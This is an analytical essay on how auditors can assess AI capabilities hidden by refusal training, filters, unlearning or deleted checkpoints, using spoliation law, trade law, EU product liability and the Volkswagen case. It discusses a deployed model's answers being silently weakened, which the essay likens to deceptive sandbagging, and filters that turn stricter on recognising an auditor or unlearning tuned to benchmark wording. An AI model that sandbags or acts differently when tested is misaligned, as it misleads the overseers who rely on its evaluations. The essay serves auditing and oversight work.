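Critics replied that a hidden safeguard has false positives too, but nobody can report them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that Anthropic would lose the complaints it needs to make its classifiers more precise, and that it could widen the safeguard without outsiders noticing. The essay also asks why, if hiding a safeguard gives better protection, Anthropic did not hide its safeguards against cyberattacks, which seem a more serious danger. Anthropic's answer about speed and precision doesn't fully explain the difference.

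*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also argues that the hidden safeguard would damage trust more than even ten times as many visible fallbacks, because far more than 0.03 percent of users would start to suspect sabotage whenever an answer looked odd. This is right at least for testing, since an auditor can work around many marked interruptions but can't correct for a few unmarked ones.

The same commentary points out that every AI company already inhibits some of its models' answers in ways that users can't see. Ordinary training does this, but it changes the model for everyone who uses that version. Anthropic's safeguard came on only for certain requests, so two researchers testing Fable 5 on different subjects could unknowingly be testing different systems.

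### Was the system card enough notice?

Anthropic published the passage on the day of release, on page 13 of the 319-page card. In it, the company named the subject and the methods, said plainly that users would not see the safeguard working, and estimated how many requests it would affect. This disclosure is very different from concealing a safeguard altogether, and would be a weak basis for penalising the company.

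It was still poor notice for independent researchers. The launch post, which many more people would read, listed the areas the classifiers covered and said users would be told about fallbacks. That promise applied only to the three areas listed, but readers had no reason to look for a fourth. A university group running a standard benchmark can't be expected to search hundreds of pages in case the model's answers have been deliberately weakened. Some testers may not have had the card. Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5 before its launch and recorded visible fallbacks on about 8 percent of the tasks in its main index, but it could not have counted any hidden ones.

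A more prominent warning would have solved only part of the problem. A researcher who had read page 13 would have known to treat a low score on frontier-development tasks as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, but not which answers to discard. To measure the model itself, the researcher would have needed either a mark on each affected answer or a version without the safeguard. Anthropic now provides the mark, since its API gives a reason whenever it blocks a request. But Anthropic introduced this change gradually, so anyone who tested Fable 5 on frontier-development tasks in the model's first days would have to repeat the test to be sure of the result.

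The disclosure also gave auditors some evidence about capability. Anthropic said it had added the safeguard in light of recent models' ability to speed up their own development. An auditor who recorded a low score in those first days could therefore reasonably assume that the underlying model was useful for frontier AI work, but not that it could replace human researchers, which both Anthropic and METR doubted.

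### Forethought's proposals

Developers publish specifications of how they want their models to behave, and train the models to follow them. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that the Fable 5 episode shows the limits of these documents. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should help as well as it can or be open about where it falls short, and should not sandbag deceptively. The hidden safeguard pushed the deployed system towards behaviour the constitution forbids, even though Anthropic had not changed the constitution.

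Forethought worries that a company could use the same technique, without disclosing it, to give different answers to a particular political party, demographic group or individual. Governments might also press companies to alter answers, as they have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain speech.

It first proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under particular conditions. Companies would also have to prominently disclose any other conditional interventions. Employees who discovered a breach would then have clear grounds for reporting it, as they would if the company broke its model specification.

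The pledge's ban on undisclosed interventions would not have stopped Anthropic, which had disclosed the safeguard. Only the requirement that disclosure be prominent would have applied, and Anthropic could have met it with a paragraph in the launch post while continuing to weaken answers without marking them. To protect outside tests, the pledge would need to require a notice with each altered answer.

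Forethought also suggests that specifications should cover the whole system as well as the model. A company could declare that its existing specification applies equally to any deployment, or it could write a separate "system spec". A system spec that listed every classifier, prompt change and other intervention between the user's request and the answer could be especially useful to auditors, who would then know what to ask the developer to switch off. The developer would have to keep the list up to date, because safeguards can change quickly. For example, Fable 5 gave a normal answer to "What is protein?" within a day or so of the fallback.

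Forethought acknowledges that voluntary promises offer fairly weak protection and thinks third-party verification should eventually replace them. A verifier would need to send the same requests to the public system and to a version without the safeguards, then compare the answers.

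## Lost evidence in US courts and the adverse inference

A verifier can compare a public model with an unrestricted version only if the unrestricted version still exists and the developer agrees to show it. US courts have long dealt with litigants who destroy, lose or withhold evidence. Adams's *Reconsidering Spoliation* (2012) defines spoliation as destroying or materially altering evidence so that the court or an opponent can't use it. Courts originally responded by instructing juries that the lost evidence would have been unfavourable to the party who lost it. This is now usually called an adverse inference.

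One justification for the adverse inference is that people seldom destroy documents that help them, so a company that shreds a contract during a lawsuit probably feared what was in it. Another is deterrence, since without some penalty a party with a ruinous document would do better to destroy it.

Neither justification fits accidents very well. A clerk who wipes the wrong tape isn't trying to hide what was on it, so a jury can infer little about the contents from the loss. But the loss hurts the opponent as much as deliberate destruction would. Until 2015, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a careless party should face an adverse inference.

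### When carelessness was enough

*Residential Funding Corporation v. DeGeorge Financial Corp* (2002) was an influential decision against careless parties by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. In a contract dispute, DeGeorge asked Residential Funding for its e-mails. Residential hired a vendor to recover them from backup tapes, but produced none from October to December 1998, the months that mattered most. It did not hand over the tapes until a few days before the trial. DeGeorge's own vendor then took four days to locate 950,000 e-mails from November and December.

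DeGeorge asked the trial judge to tell jurors to presume that the missing e-mails would have disproved Residential's case. The judge found neither bad faith nor gross negligence and refused, and the jury awarded Residential $96.4 million. The Second Circuit held that the judge had applied the wrong standard. DeGeorge needed to show that Residential had a duty to produce the e-mails, that it had a "culpable state of mind", for which ordinary negligence was enough, and that a reasonable juror could find that the e-mails would have helped DeGeorge. The court reasoned that whoever was responsible for the missing evidence should bear the risk that it was damaging.

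That is a fair way to allocate a risk, but it can give jurors a false picture of the facts. DeGeorge's vendor printed about 4,000 e-mails during the trial. Only 30 were relevant to the requests, and none seemed to hurt Residential. These were less than half a percent of the e-mails the vendor had located, so the rest might have been more damaging. But nothing in the sample supported the presumption DeGeorge wanted.

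Residential had been slow and uncooperative, which the court called "purposeful sluggishness", but as far as the court could tell, it had not destroyed anything. The Second Circuit held that obstructing an opponent in bad faith, or through gross negligence, could support an adverse inference even if the obstruction did not make the evidence unavailable. The court also expected more cooperation as the trial approached. Outside evaluators who get a week to test a model before its release face a similar problem if the developer spends most of that week answering a technical question.

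### The steps of Rule 37(e)

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), as amended in December 2015, changed the law for electronic evidence. A checkpoint is a computer file, so the amended rule would cover it. Joseph (2015), in *Rule 37(e)*, explains the conditions, which a court can take in this order:

1. **Duty.** The party must have had a duty to preserve the information. The duty begins when someone sues, or when a lawsuit becomes reasonably foreseeable. The rule doesn't apply to anything lost earlier.
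2. **Loss.** The information must be gone. If another copy turns up, this rule provides no remedy, even against a party who tried to destroy every copy.
3. **Reasonable steps.** The party must have failed to take reasonable steps to keep the information. Courts don't require perfection, and they consider the party's resources and its experience of litigation.
4. **Replacement.** The parties must be unable to restore the information or find an equivalent through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial.
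5. **Remedy.** If the loss has harmed the opponent's case, the court may do what is necessary to cure that harm, but no more. Only if the party intended to deprive the opponent of the information may the court presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury to do so, or end the case in the opponent's favour.

Measures that cure harm can still be severe. A court may bar a party from using related evidence, or let the opponent tell the jury about the loss. But it may not use these measures to impose what is in effect an adverse inference. Even when a court finds intent, it does not have to impose the harshest sanctions. *Amended Rule 37(e)*, another article on the change, notes that the drafters did not think culpability alone justified them.

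The committee that drafted the amendment explicitly rejected *Residential Funding*. It reasoned that deliberate destruction suggests the evidence was damaging to the party that destroyed it, but that negligence, even gross negligence, does not. Under the new rule, an adverse inference must rest on what the loss reveals about the evidence, and fairness to the opponent can justify only measures that repair the harm the loss caused.

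### The missing taser video

The Second Circuit's *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) shows how hard it is to prove intent. Richard Hoffer sued police officers in Yonkers, New York, over his 2016 arrest. Hoffer said an officer, Goff, tased him twice while he lay face down and incapacitated. Goff said he fired the taser from about ten feet away during a struggle, then pressed it against Hoffer's back when Hoffer seemed about to get up and flee.

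Goff testified that the taser made a video each time he used it, but that the first video "had somehow been overwritten". The taser's log showed only one use during the arrest, lasting eight seconds. Hoffer's girlfriend testified that she saw another officer with a USB drive at the police station and heard the officer tell Goff, "It shows everything that we did and nothing that he did."

Hoffer asked for an adverse inference instruction, but the trial judge doubted that the first video had ever existed. The first shot might not have triggered a recording, or both uses might have fallen within the same eight seconds. The judge also found no evidence that anyone had destroyed a video on purpose. The officers had testified that Goff used the taser twice, which would be odd if they were trying to hide one use. Hoffer's lawyer could still mention the missing video in closing arguments, but the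 jury found for the officers.

On appeal, Hoffer argued that negligence should be enough for an adverse inference, as it had been in *Residential Funding*. The Second Circuit disagreed, holding that for electronic evidence, even knowingly destroying a file is not enough unless the party did it to deprive the opponent of the information. But the court rejected a stricter standard of proof, so the party seeking the inference has to show only that this intent is more likely than not. *Residential Funding* still applies to paper and physical objects.

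Hoffer lost despite a witness who said she had heard an officer discussing the footage. The trial judge was sceptical of her testimony, but an auditor would rarely have even that much evidence of a developer's motives. Auditors may also struggle to show that a missing file ever existed. A developer can save many checkpoints during training, and an outsider has no list of them unless the developer supplies one.

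### Deleted logs in the OpenAI litigation

The copyright cases against OpenAI in federal court in New York have led to a long dispute over deleted AI data. The New York Times sued in December 2023, and other news organisations and authors have brought similar cases. The news organisations want logs of ChatGPT conversations so they can show how often it reproduced their articles.

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. This resembles the reasoning behind the adverse inference for spoliation, but it concerns the users' motives, not OpenAI's.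 If Stein is right, the surviving logs could understate infringement, even though many people delete chats for privacy.

The closest ruling to the problem of suppressed models came in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. Those logs show what ChatGPT did without the filter, which testing it today would not reveal because the tests would show only what gets past the filter. OpenAI still had the logs, so Wang did not need to presume what they contained. The ruling was about producing evidence, and Wang postponed deciding on sanctions, so the ruling does not settle when a deletion justifies an adverse inference.

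On 9 July, the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the news organisations call themselves, filed a new motion for sanctions. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and kept deleting them after Wang's order. The parties had agreed on a sample of 20 million conversations, but the plaintiffs say OpenAI had to replace more than a million of them because it was still deleting data. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell jurors, as a binding finding, that complete logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying of their work.

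These are the plaintiffs' allegations. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the plaintiffs want an "end run around proving their case". The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

To get an adverse inference under Rule 37(e), the plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI deleted the logs to keep them out of the case. That will be difficult for chats that users chose to delete. The plaintiffs also complain that OpenAI made tens of billions of logs unsearchable by compressing them, but the compressed logs still exist and OpenAI may be able to restore them. The deletions after May 2025 could be easier to punish, because a separate part of Rule 37 lets courts sanction a party for disobeying an order and does not require intent to deprive the other side of evidence.

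Another dispute, over two datasets of books that OpenAI deleted, shows how hard it can be to find out why a company deleted something. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again* (2025) reports a ruling that OpenAI had given up the confidentiality of its lawyers' communications about the deletion by relying on its own good faith. But *Privilege Preserved*, a summary by the law firm Sterne Kessler, reports that in February 2026 a judge let OpenAI keep its attorney communications confidential. An auditor would find it even harder to learn the reason, because auditors can't compel anyone to testify.

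### Four kinds of suppression under the rule

Suppose someone sues a developer over harm that a model allegedly caused, and the case depends partly on what the model could do before suppression. The table applies each step of Rule 37(e) to four situations.

| Situation | Duty to preserve | Loss | Reasonable steps | Replacement | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, earlier checkpoint kept | Yes | None | Yes | Unnecessary | Order to produce the checkpoint |
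| Output filter | Yes | None, if the developer can switch it off | Yes | Unnecessary | Order to allow tests without the filter |
| Unlearning, then deletion of the earlier checkpoint | Only if a lawsuit was foreseeable at the time | Yes | Probably not, if the duty existed | Partial | Cure for any harm to the opponent's case |
| Deletion after an auditor's request | Yes, in a lawsuit | Yes | No | Partial | Cure, or an adverse inference on proof of intent |

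If the developer kept the checkpoint from before refusal training, the plaintiff can ask for an order to produce it. If the developer disobeyed, the court could treat the disputed capability as established. The same is usually true of a model behind an output filter, because the filter can be switched off. But if the dispute is about what users received last March, and the developer has since retrained the model, switching off the filter won't recreate the old answers, which only the logs would show.

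The outcome for an unlearned model depends on when the developer deleted the earlier checkpoint. If a lawsuit wasn't yet foreseeable, the rule doesn't apply. If it was, the developer would struggle to argue that keeping the checkpoint was too expensive, because storing a copy costs little compared with training a frontier model.

The court would then consider substitutes for the lost checkpoint. A reliable record of its test scores might be enough if the dispute was only about how much the model had known. Fine-tuning the unlearned model would be a rougher substitute, because it may not restore the original score. If neither was good enough, the court could bar the developer from citing a low score as proof that the model lacked the knowledge. An auditor could do the equivalent by treating the score as a minimum estimate of what the model knew. Neither step requires a finding about the developer's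 motive.

The court could go further and presume that the checkpoint was dangerous only if it found that the developer deleted it to keep it from the plaintiff. A developer might have other reasons, such as saving storage or preventing anyone from stealing the more dangerous version.

Deleting a checkpoint after an auditor has asked for it is much more suspicious. But an automatic clean-up might have removed the file because nobody told the engineers to stop it. That would be a failure to take reasonable steps, but not necessarily an attempt to hide anything. Evidence of intent would be stronger if the developer departed from its usual deletion schedule, deleted the requested checkpoint but kept those saved just before and after, or already had internal results showing what the auditor would find.

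Even a justified adverse inference would support only the conclusion that the model was dangerous before unlearning. The auditor also needs to know whether the unlearning worked. Fine-tuning the released model can help answer that, even if the developer has deleted the old checkpoint.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The duty to preserve evidence in Rule 37(e) is owed to the courts and depends on an actual or foreseeable lawsuit. An audit is not litigation, so a developer usually has no duty to preserve a checkpoint for an auditor. If a developer deletes an old checkpoint when nobody is suing, a US court usually would not call it spoliation, even if an auditor would have liked to see the checkpoint.

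A contract, a statute or the developer's own policy could create a duty to keep checkpoints for audits. Joseph explains that breaking such a duty is not automatically spoliation in a lawsuit, but it can be evidence of intent if the party knew about the duty and customarily honoured it. An agreement to keep checkpoints would matter more in an audit than in a lawsuit, because it might be the only duty the developer had. Without one, the auditor has little basis for penalising the developer for deleting checkpoints.

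Auditors also lack a court's powers and its neutrality. They can't order a developer to produce a checkpoint or question its engineers under oath. An auditor who drew an adverse inference would be both the party deprived of the evidence and the judge of why it was missing. A trial has to end in a decision for one side, but an auditor can report that the capability is unknown and recommend precautions on that basis. Auditors therefore need a presumption less than courts do, although some other areas of law allow presumptions without proof of intent.

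### How much a refusal shows

Even without a legal duty, a developer's conduct can be evidence about its model. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often developers of dangerous models behave in that way than developers of safe ones:

odds after = odds before × (rate among dangerous models ÷ rate among safe models)

Suppose there are 1,000 models, each from a different developer. Before asking for access, an auditor thinks 300 of them are dangerous, so the chance that any one model is dangerous is 30 percent. All the numbers in the table are invented.

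| What the auditor observes | Among 300 dangerous models | Among 700 safe models | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer refuses ordinary access | 80%, or 240 | 40%, or 280 | 46% |
| Developer refuses secure on-site access | 50%, or 150 | 5%, or 35 | 81% |
| Developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests | 100%, or 300 | 100%, or 700 | 30% |
| Checkpoint is missing, reason unknown | 30%, or 90 | 21%, or 147 | 38% |
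| Developer deliberately deleted the checkpoint | 10%, or 30 | 1%, or 7 | 81% |

When the auditor asks for an ordinary copy of the unrestricted model, many developers of safe models refuse because they worry about theft or trade secrets. A refusal therefore raises the chance that the model is dangerous to only 46 percent. Secure on-site access removes most of those worries. Fewer developers then refuse, and most that still do have dangerous models, so a refusal raises the chance to 81 percent. An auditor who wants to draw conclusions from refusals should first offer terms that a developer with a safe model could accept.

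The auditor learns nothing from refusal training in this example because every developer uses it. A safeguard that developers add mainly to capable models would be informative. If 90 percent of dangerous models and 30 percent of safe ones had it, finding it would raise the chance that a model is dangerous to 56 percent. The auditor could reasonably draw that inference about the model, but it would be no reason to blame the developer.

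The last two rows show why the drafters of Rule 37(e) insisted on intent. Both rows are based on the assumption that a fifth of all developers lose the checkpoint by accident, whether or not the model is dangerous, and that a few others, most of them with dangerous models, delete it on purpose. If the auditor knows only that the checkpoint is missing, the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 30 to 38 percent, and the chance that the developer deleted the checkpoint deliberately is 16 percent (37 of 237). Proof of deliberate deletion raises the chance of danger to 81 percent.

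Nobody has measured these rates for real developers, so an auditor can be more confident about the direction of the change than its size. The result also depends on the starting estimate. If 5 percent of models were dangerous, even a refusal of secure access would raise the chance that a model is dangerous to only 34 percent. An auditor should therefore be slower to presume danger in a small model than in one whose closest competitors have already shown the capability.

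The inference also depends on the developer having some idea of what the auditor would find. A company that has never tested its helpful-only model may suspect a bad result, but it can't be refusing because it has seen one. Before treating a refusal as strong evidence, the auditor should ask whether the developer has run the test itself and, if so, whether it will share the results.

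## Withheld evidence, safety fixes and test cheating in other law

US trade officials can draw an adverse inference against a company without showing that it meant to hide anything. They resemble auditors more than judges do, because they rely on questionnaires sent to foreign companies they can't subpoena.

### Unanswered questions in trade investigations

A foreign company is "dumping" when it sells goods in the United States for less than their fair value, which is usually the price it charges at home. The Department of Commerce calculates the difference, called the dumping margin, and the government collects a duty to offset it. When a company doesn't supply the figures Commerce needs, Commerce follows section 1677e of Title 19 of the U.S. Code, *Determinations on basis of facts available*.

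Commerce must first fill the gap with "facts otherwise available" if information is missing, or if a party withholds it, misses a deadline, significantly impedes the investigation or supplies figures that Commerce can't verify. If Commerce separately finds that the party failed to cooperate "by not acting to the best of its ability", it may then choose the available facts that are worst for the party, up to the highest margin from any stage of the same case. It should still check most second-hand information against independent sources where practicable.

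An auditor could work in the same way. Suppose a model scores 27 percent on a test of hazardous knowledge, and the auditor can't test the helpful-only version. Three similar models score 48, 60 and 72 percent without their safeguards. To fill the gap neutrally, the auditor might base precautions on the middle score, 60. If the developer had not done its best to help, the auditor could use 72, after checking that the model with that score was comparable. The auditor could not choose a figure such as 95, which no evidence supports.

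Commerce sometimes stops at the neutral stage. It asked Ningbo, a Chinese manufacturer, for records of its purchases of plastic flakes by colour, and the company replied that it did not keep them in the ordinary course of business. Commerce worked out values from other information without assuming the worst.

### Why Nippon Steel's intentions did not matter

Judge Linn (2003), in *Nippon Steel Corporation v. United States*, explained what "the best of its ability" requires. Commerce was investigating Japanese steel. Nippon Steel sold some of its steel by actual weight and some by "theoretical" weight, estimated from the steel's dimensions, so Commerce asked for a conversion factor to compare the sales.

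In December 1998, Nippon Steel replied that Commerce didn't need a weight conversion factor. Commerce asked again, and in January the company answered that it never weighed the steel in question and so could not calculate the factor. In February, Commerce gave the affected sales the highest margin it had calculated. Nippon Steel produced the factor three days later. Its staff had never asked the factories for the information.

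The Court of International Trade thought that Commerce had to show more than a simple mistake, and eventually ordered Commerce to use the company's late figure. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed. Judge Linn read the statute literally to mean that a company must do the most it is able to do. This standard allows some mistakes, but not carelessness or inadequate record keeping, and Commerce does not have to prove motive.

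Commerce must show that a reasonable importer would have known it had to keep the information, and that this importer failed to produce it because it did not keep the required records or did not search them as hard as it could.

Rule 37(e) requires intent because an adverse inference in a lawsuit is supposed to reflect what the lost evidence probably contained. The trade rule's inference is instead meant to ensure that a company does not get a better result by failing to cooperate than it would have got by cooperating, according to the statute's official explanation, which Linn quotes. Nippon Steel's careless answers revealed little about its true margin, but accepting them without consequence would have encouraged other companies to be careless too.

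The resulting figure may therefore be wrong. Since 2015, the statute has not required Commerce to estimate what the margin would have been if the company had cooperated, or to show that the chosen margin reflects commercial reality. An auditor who borrowed the rule should be equally open that the figure may be wrong. The auditor could honestly write "We set precautions for a score of 72 because the developer did not cooperate," but not "The model would score 72."

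### What the trade rule would ask of a developer

Nippon Steel's mistake could easily happen at an AI company. An auditor might ask for a helpful-only model, and a policy employee who hasn't checked with the team that tests for dangerous capabilities might reply that none exists, even though that team uses one every week. Under Linn's standard, the auditor could draw an adverse inference even if the employee believed the answer was true.

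A deleted checkpoint is harder to hold against a developer. Statutes and regulations tell importers which records to keep, but a developer may have had no such notice about old checkpoints. Without it, an auditor could not make the first showing required of Commerce. If the auditor and developer had agreed in advance which checkpoints to keep, a careless deletion would be enough to count against the developer.

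Alder, the hypothetical company that filtered its training data and never trained an unfiltered version of its model, would also be fairly safe. If it shared its filtering records and allowed a fine-tuning test, it would have done its best, and the auditor could fill any remaining gap neutrally.

A developer may also depend on information that another company holds, such as the training records of a model it licensed. In a later Nippon Steel case, a judge found that Commerce had not shown that the company failed to make its best effort to supply data from its affiliates (Trade Law Daily, 2024). Before blaming a developer for missing records, an auditor should likewise ask whether the developer could have obtained them.

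The adverse inference in the 2003 case covered only the sales with missing weights, a sensible limit for audits too. A developer who blocks a biology test gives the auditor reason to assume the worst about the model's biology capabilities, but not about its hacking capabilities. The trade statute also requires Commerce to tell a company when its answer is deficient and, if time permits, let the company correct it. An auditor should do the same, especially if the first request was unclear about which version of the model it covered.

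The analogy is weakest on the risk of cooperating. Nippon Steel risked little by asking its factories for some steel weights, whereas a developer that hands over an unguarded model risks a dangerous leak. "The best of its ability" should therefore mean offering secure access, and a developer that proposes testing on its own servers instead of sending a copy is cooperating.

### A presumed defect in EU product law

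The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies a presumption to a narrower kind of withholding. It lets people claim compensation for injury, property damage or loss of personal data caused by a defective product, without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. Software counts as a product, including an AI system that customers use over the internet, and the system's developer counts as its manufacturer.

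If a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible and requests disclosure, Article 9 requires the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. If the defendant doesn't comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product is defective.

The claimant does not have to prove why the defendant withheld the evidence. According to the directive's preamble, the presumption is meant to encourage defendants to disclose. The trade rule has a similar rationale, but the EU rule applies only after a court has examined the request. The defendant can also rebut the presumption, for example by producing the evidence after all.

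Even if the court presumes a defect, the claimant must prove the damage and show that the defect caused it, although the court will presume the causal link if the damage is typical of that kind of defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, which is a different test from whether it has a dangerous capability. A model that can produce a great deal of information about poisons might not be defective if its safeguards are good, while a much less capable one might be defective if it gives a child dangerous advice.

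The directive does not treat information as a product, so an AI developer might argue that a harmful answer is information, like a passage in an e-book, rather than a fault in the software. If that argument succeeded, the presumption about withheld evidence would be of little use to the claimant.

### Trade secrets and missing files

Companies often cite trade secrets when refusing access to a model. Article 9 requires courts to consider the interest in protecting those secrets, but secrecy alone doesn't justify withholding evidence. A court can restrict who sees a document, limit attendance at hearings or release a redacted version. For an audit, the closest equivalent is testing on the developer's servers. A developer who rejected even that would need a reason besides secrecy.

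The directive deals less well with evidence that no longer exists. A deleted checkpoint is probably not "at the defendant's disposal", so on a plain reading the presumption would not apply, and a developer who deleted the file could be better off than one who kept it and refused to produce it. National law may still provide a sanction. Article 10 also partly helps, because it requires courts to presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The preamble's example is a product that lacks legally required logging. Lawmakers could close much of the gap by making it a mandatory safety requirement to keep a record of capability.

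It is also unclear how much new evidence a developer would have to create. The preamble covers documents that a defendant compiles from evidence it already has. A table of old test results would fit that description, but new experiments on a helpful-only model seem to go beyond it. If the developer never ran the tests, the claimant may need access to the model itself.

Even after full disclosure, a claimant may be unable to prove how an AI system caused harm. A court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulty, particularly because of technical complexity, and shows that the disputed point is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain the system's inner workings to establish the difficulty. But difficulty alone is not enough, and an auditor who can't tell what a model knows likewise needs some positive reason to presume a capability.

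### Which models the directive covers

The directive as first published applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but the old rules continued only for products placed before that date, so neither covered products placed on the market that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed the gap by applying the new rules to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

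Most models now in use went on sale before then, and the old rules will generally continue to apply to them. But if a developer substantially modifies a product through a software update, the result counts as a new product. Where no specific safety rule defines a substantial modification, an update counts as one only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the developer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a hazard, increases one or changes its nature. Adding a filter would not normally meet that test, but giving an old chatbot control of laboratory equipment might.

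Claimants also need national laws that put the directive into effect. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, since updated) lists Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted theirs by August 2026. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany passed its law on 8 October, but that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Courts in different countries may therefore start applying the presumption at different times.

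### Safety measures after an injury

The directive protects manufacturers who improve their products. Under Article 7, a court can't find a product defective solely because a better version, including an update, came out later. American law goes further and often excludes evidence of the improvement.

Rule 407, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, covers measures that would have made an earlier injury or harm less likely. A claimant can't use such a measure to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The textbook *Understanding Evidence* gives two reasons for the rule. The more important is that allowing this use could discourage people from making things safer. The other is that a repair proves little about fault, because an owner might make it out of kindness or to keep customers.

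Suppose a company called Cedar releases a model in March 2027. In May, a customer uses the model's advice to poison someone, and in June Cedar uses unlearning to remove the relevant chemistry. If the victim sues in a US federal court, the victim's lawyer can't tell the jury that the June change proves the March model was defective.

The lawyer might be able to mention the change for another purpose. If Cedar argues that nobody could have removed the knowledge, the June change can help show that removal was feasible. If Cedar claims that a reseller controlled the model, the change can help show that Cedar did. And if an engineer testifies that the model never contained the chemistry knowledge, the lawyer may be able to challenge the testimony by asking why Cedar removed it. Courts tend to treat this last use cautiously, since almost any denial of fault could otherwise let the evidence in.

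Rule 407 also covers only measures taken after the event that caused the harm, according to a 1997 committee note reproduced in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010). If Cedar had released a safer version in April and the poisoner had used an old downloaded copy in May, the rule would not keep the April version out of evidence. Nor would it cover refusal training that Cedar completed before the March launch. Most of the suppression an auditor meets predates any harm, so developers can appeal to the rule's reasoning, but the rule itself would not apply.

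Rule 407 also doesn't hide the original product, so the victim could still ask for the March checkpoint and the results of Cedar's tests on it. The rule prevents a jury from treating a repair as an admission of fault, but it doesn't require anyone to judge the old model by how the repaired one behaves. An auditor who looked only at Cedar's June model would be wrongly judging the March checkpoint that way.

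### Would counting suppression discourage safeguards?

The reason behind Rule 407 is that companies will build fewer safeguards if safeguards count against them. A developer could argue that auditors should ignore suppression for the same reason. Whether that argument is right depends on how the auditor uses the suppression.

Suppose a developer's model would score 70 percent on hazardous knowledge without suppression. Either refusal training or data filtering would lower its public score to 27 percent, but only filtering would keep the knowledge out of the model. The table shows the score the auditor would use to set precautions under three possible policies.

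| Auditor's policy | No suppression | Refusal training | Effective data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the public score | 70 | 27 | 27 |
| Test behind the suppression, and presume 70 if the developer provides no good evidence | 70 | 70 | 27 with good evidence, otherwise 70 |
| Test behind the suppression, and penalise it | 70 | 70 and a penalty | 27 and a penalty |

The objection succeeds against the last policy, which would perversely leave a developer who added refusal training worse off than one who released the model without safeguards.

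That argument fails if auditors test for the capabilities behind the suppression. Refusal training then doesn't change the developer's capability rating, and the safeguards can still earn credit in a separate safeguard evaluation. The developer loses only the chance to pass off a score of 70 as a 27. Accepting the public score would also create a bad incentive, because developers would get as much credit for refusal training as for filtering.

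The objection has some force against the presumption, because a developer that filtered its data well but couldn't prove it would get the same rating as one that hadn't filtered at all. Filtering would still protect the public, but the developer would have less reason to pay for it. The auditor can reduce this problem by announcing in advance what evidence will be enough.

Developers may respond to such incentives more than ordinary defendants do, because they expect an audit with every major release and can plan for it. A shopkeeper who mends a step may never have heard of Rule 407, or may not know that someone fell, so fear of a lawsuit can't have affected the decision. Developers' ability to plan makes the third policy especially harmful, but it also makes them more likely to exploit the first.

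### Defeat devices and Volkswagen

Emissions law deals with controls that make a product look better in a test than it is in use. US regulations define a defeat device as a control that makes a vehicle's emissions system less effective under conditions drivers can reasonably expect to meet. Exceptions include conditions that the official test already substantially covers and controls that protect the vehicle from damage or accidents. A manufacturer that installs a defeat device can face a penalty for every vehicle, even if regulators don't prove that it meant to deceive them.

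Volkswagen deliberately cheated on emissions tests. It sold about half a million diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official laboratory test from signals such as steering, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose the discrepancy by using portable instruments to measure cars' emissions in ordinary driving. In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three federal crimes, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents.

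The corresponding question for an AI model is whether a control works the same way during an audit as in normal use. Ordinary refusal training does, because the model refuses the same dangerous request from an auditor or a customer. So does a filter that covers every account. Either can hide the underlying model's capabilities, but the auditor sees the product with the same safeguards as the public does.

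A filter that became stricter when it recognised an auditor's account would count as test cheating. The auditor would record a more cautious model than the one customers used, just as the laboratory recorded lower emissions than the cars produced on the road. Fable 5's hidden safeguard did not do this, because it treated customers and testers alike.

It also matters whether the tested version is more or less dangerous than the one in public use. When a developer gives an auditor a helpful-only model, the auditor sees something more dangerous than the public can use. This isn't cheating, because the auditor asked for the unguarded version to measure capability. Volkswagen's software, by contrast, cut emissions only during tests, which hid a danger that existed in normal use.

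Software can produce misleading test results without detecting that it is being tested. After the scandal, Volkswagen updated the software in affected European cars so that one emissions control worked fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius. The approval test took place within that range, so the control worked fully during the test. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the updated software was also a defeat device, since much of Europe is often colder than 15 degrees.

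Developers could make a similar mistake with benchmarks. If a company tuned its unlearning to the wording of WMDP's questions, the score could fall to 27 percent while the model still answered reworded versions of the same questions. The score would then understate what users could get from the model, although the system would not have detected an auditor and the company might not have intended to cheat.

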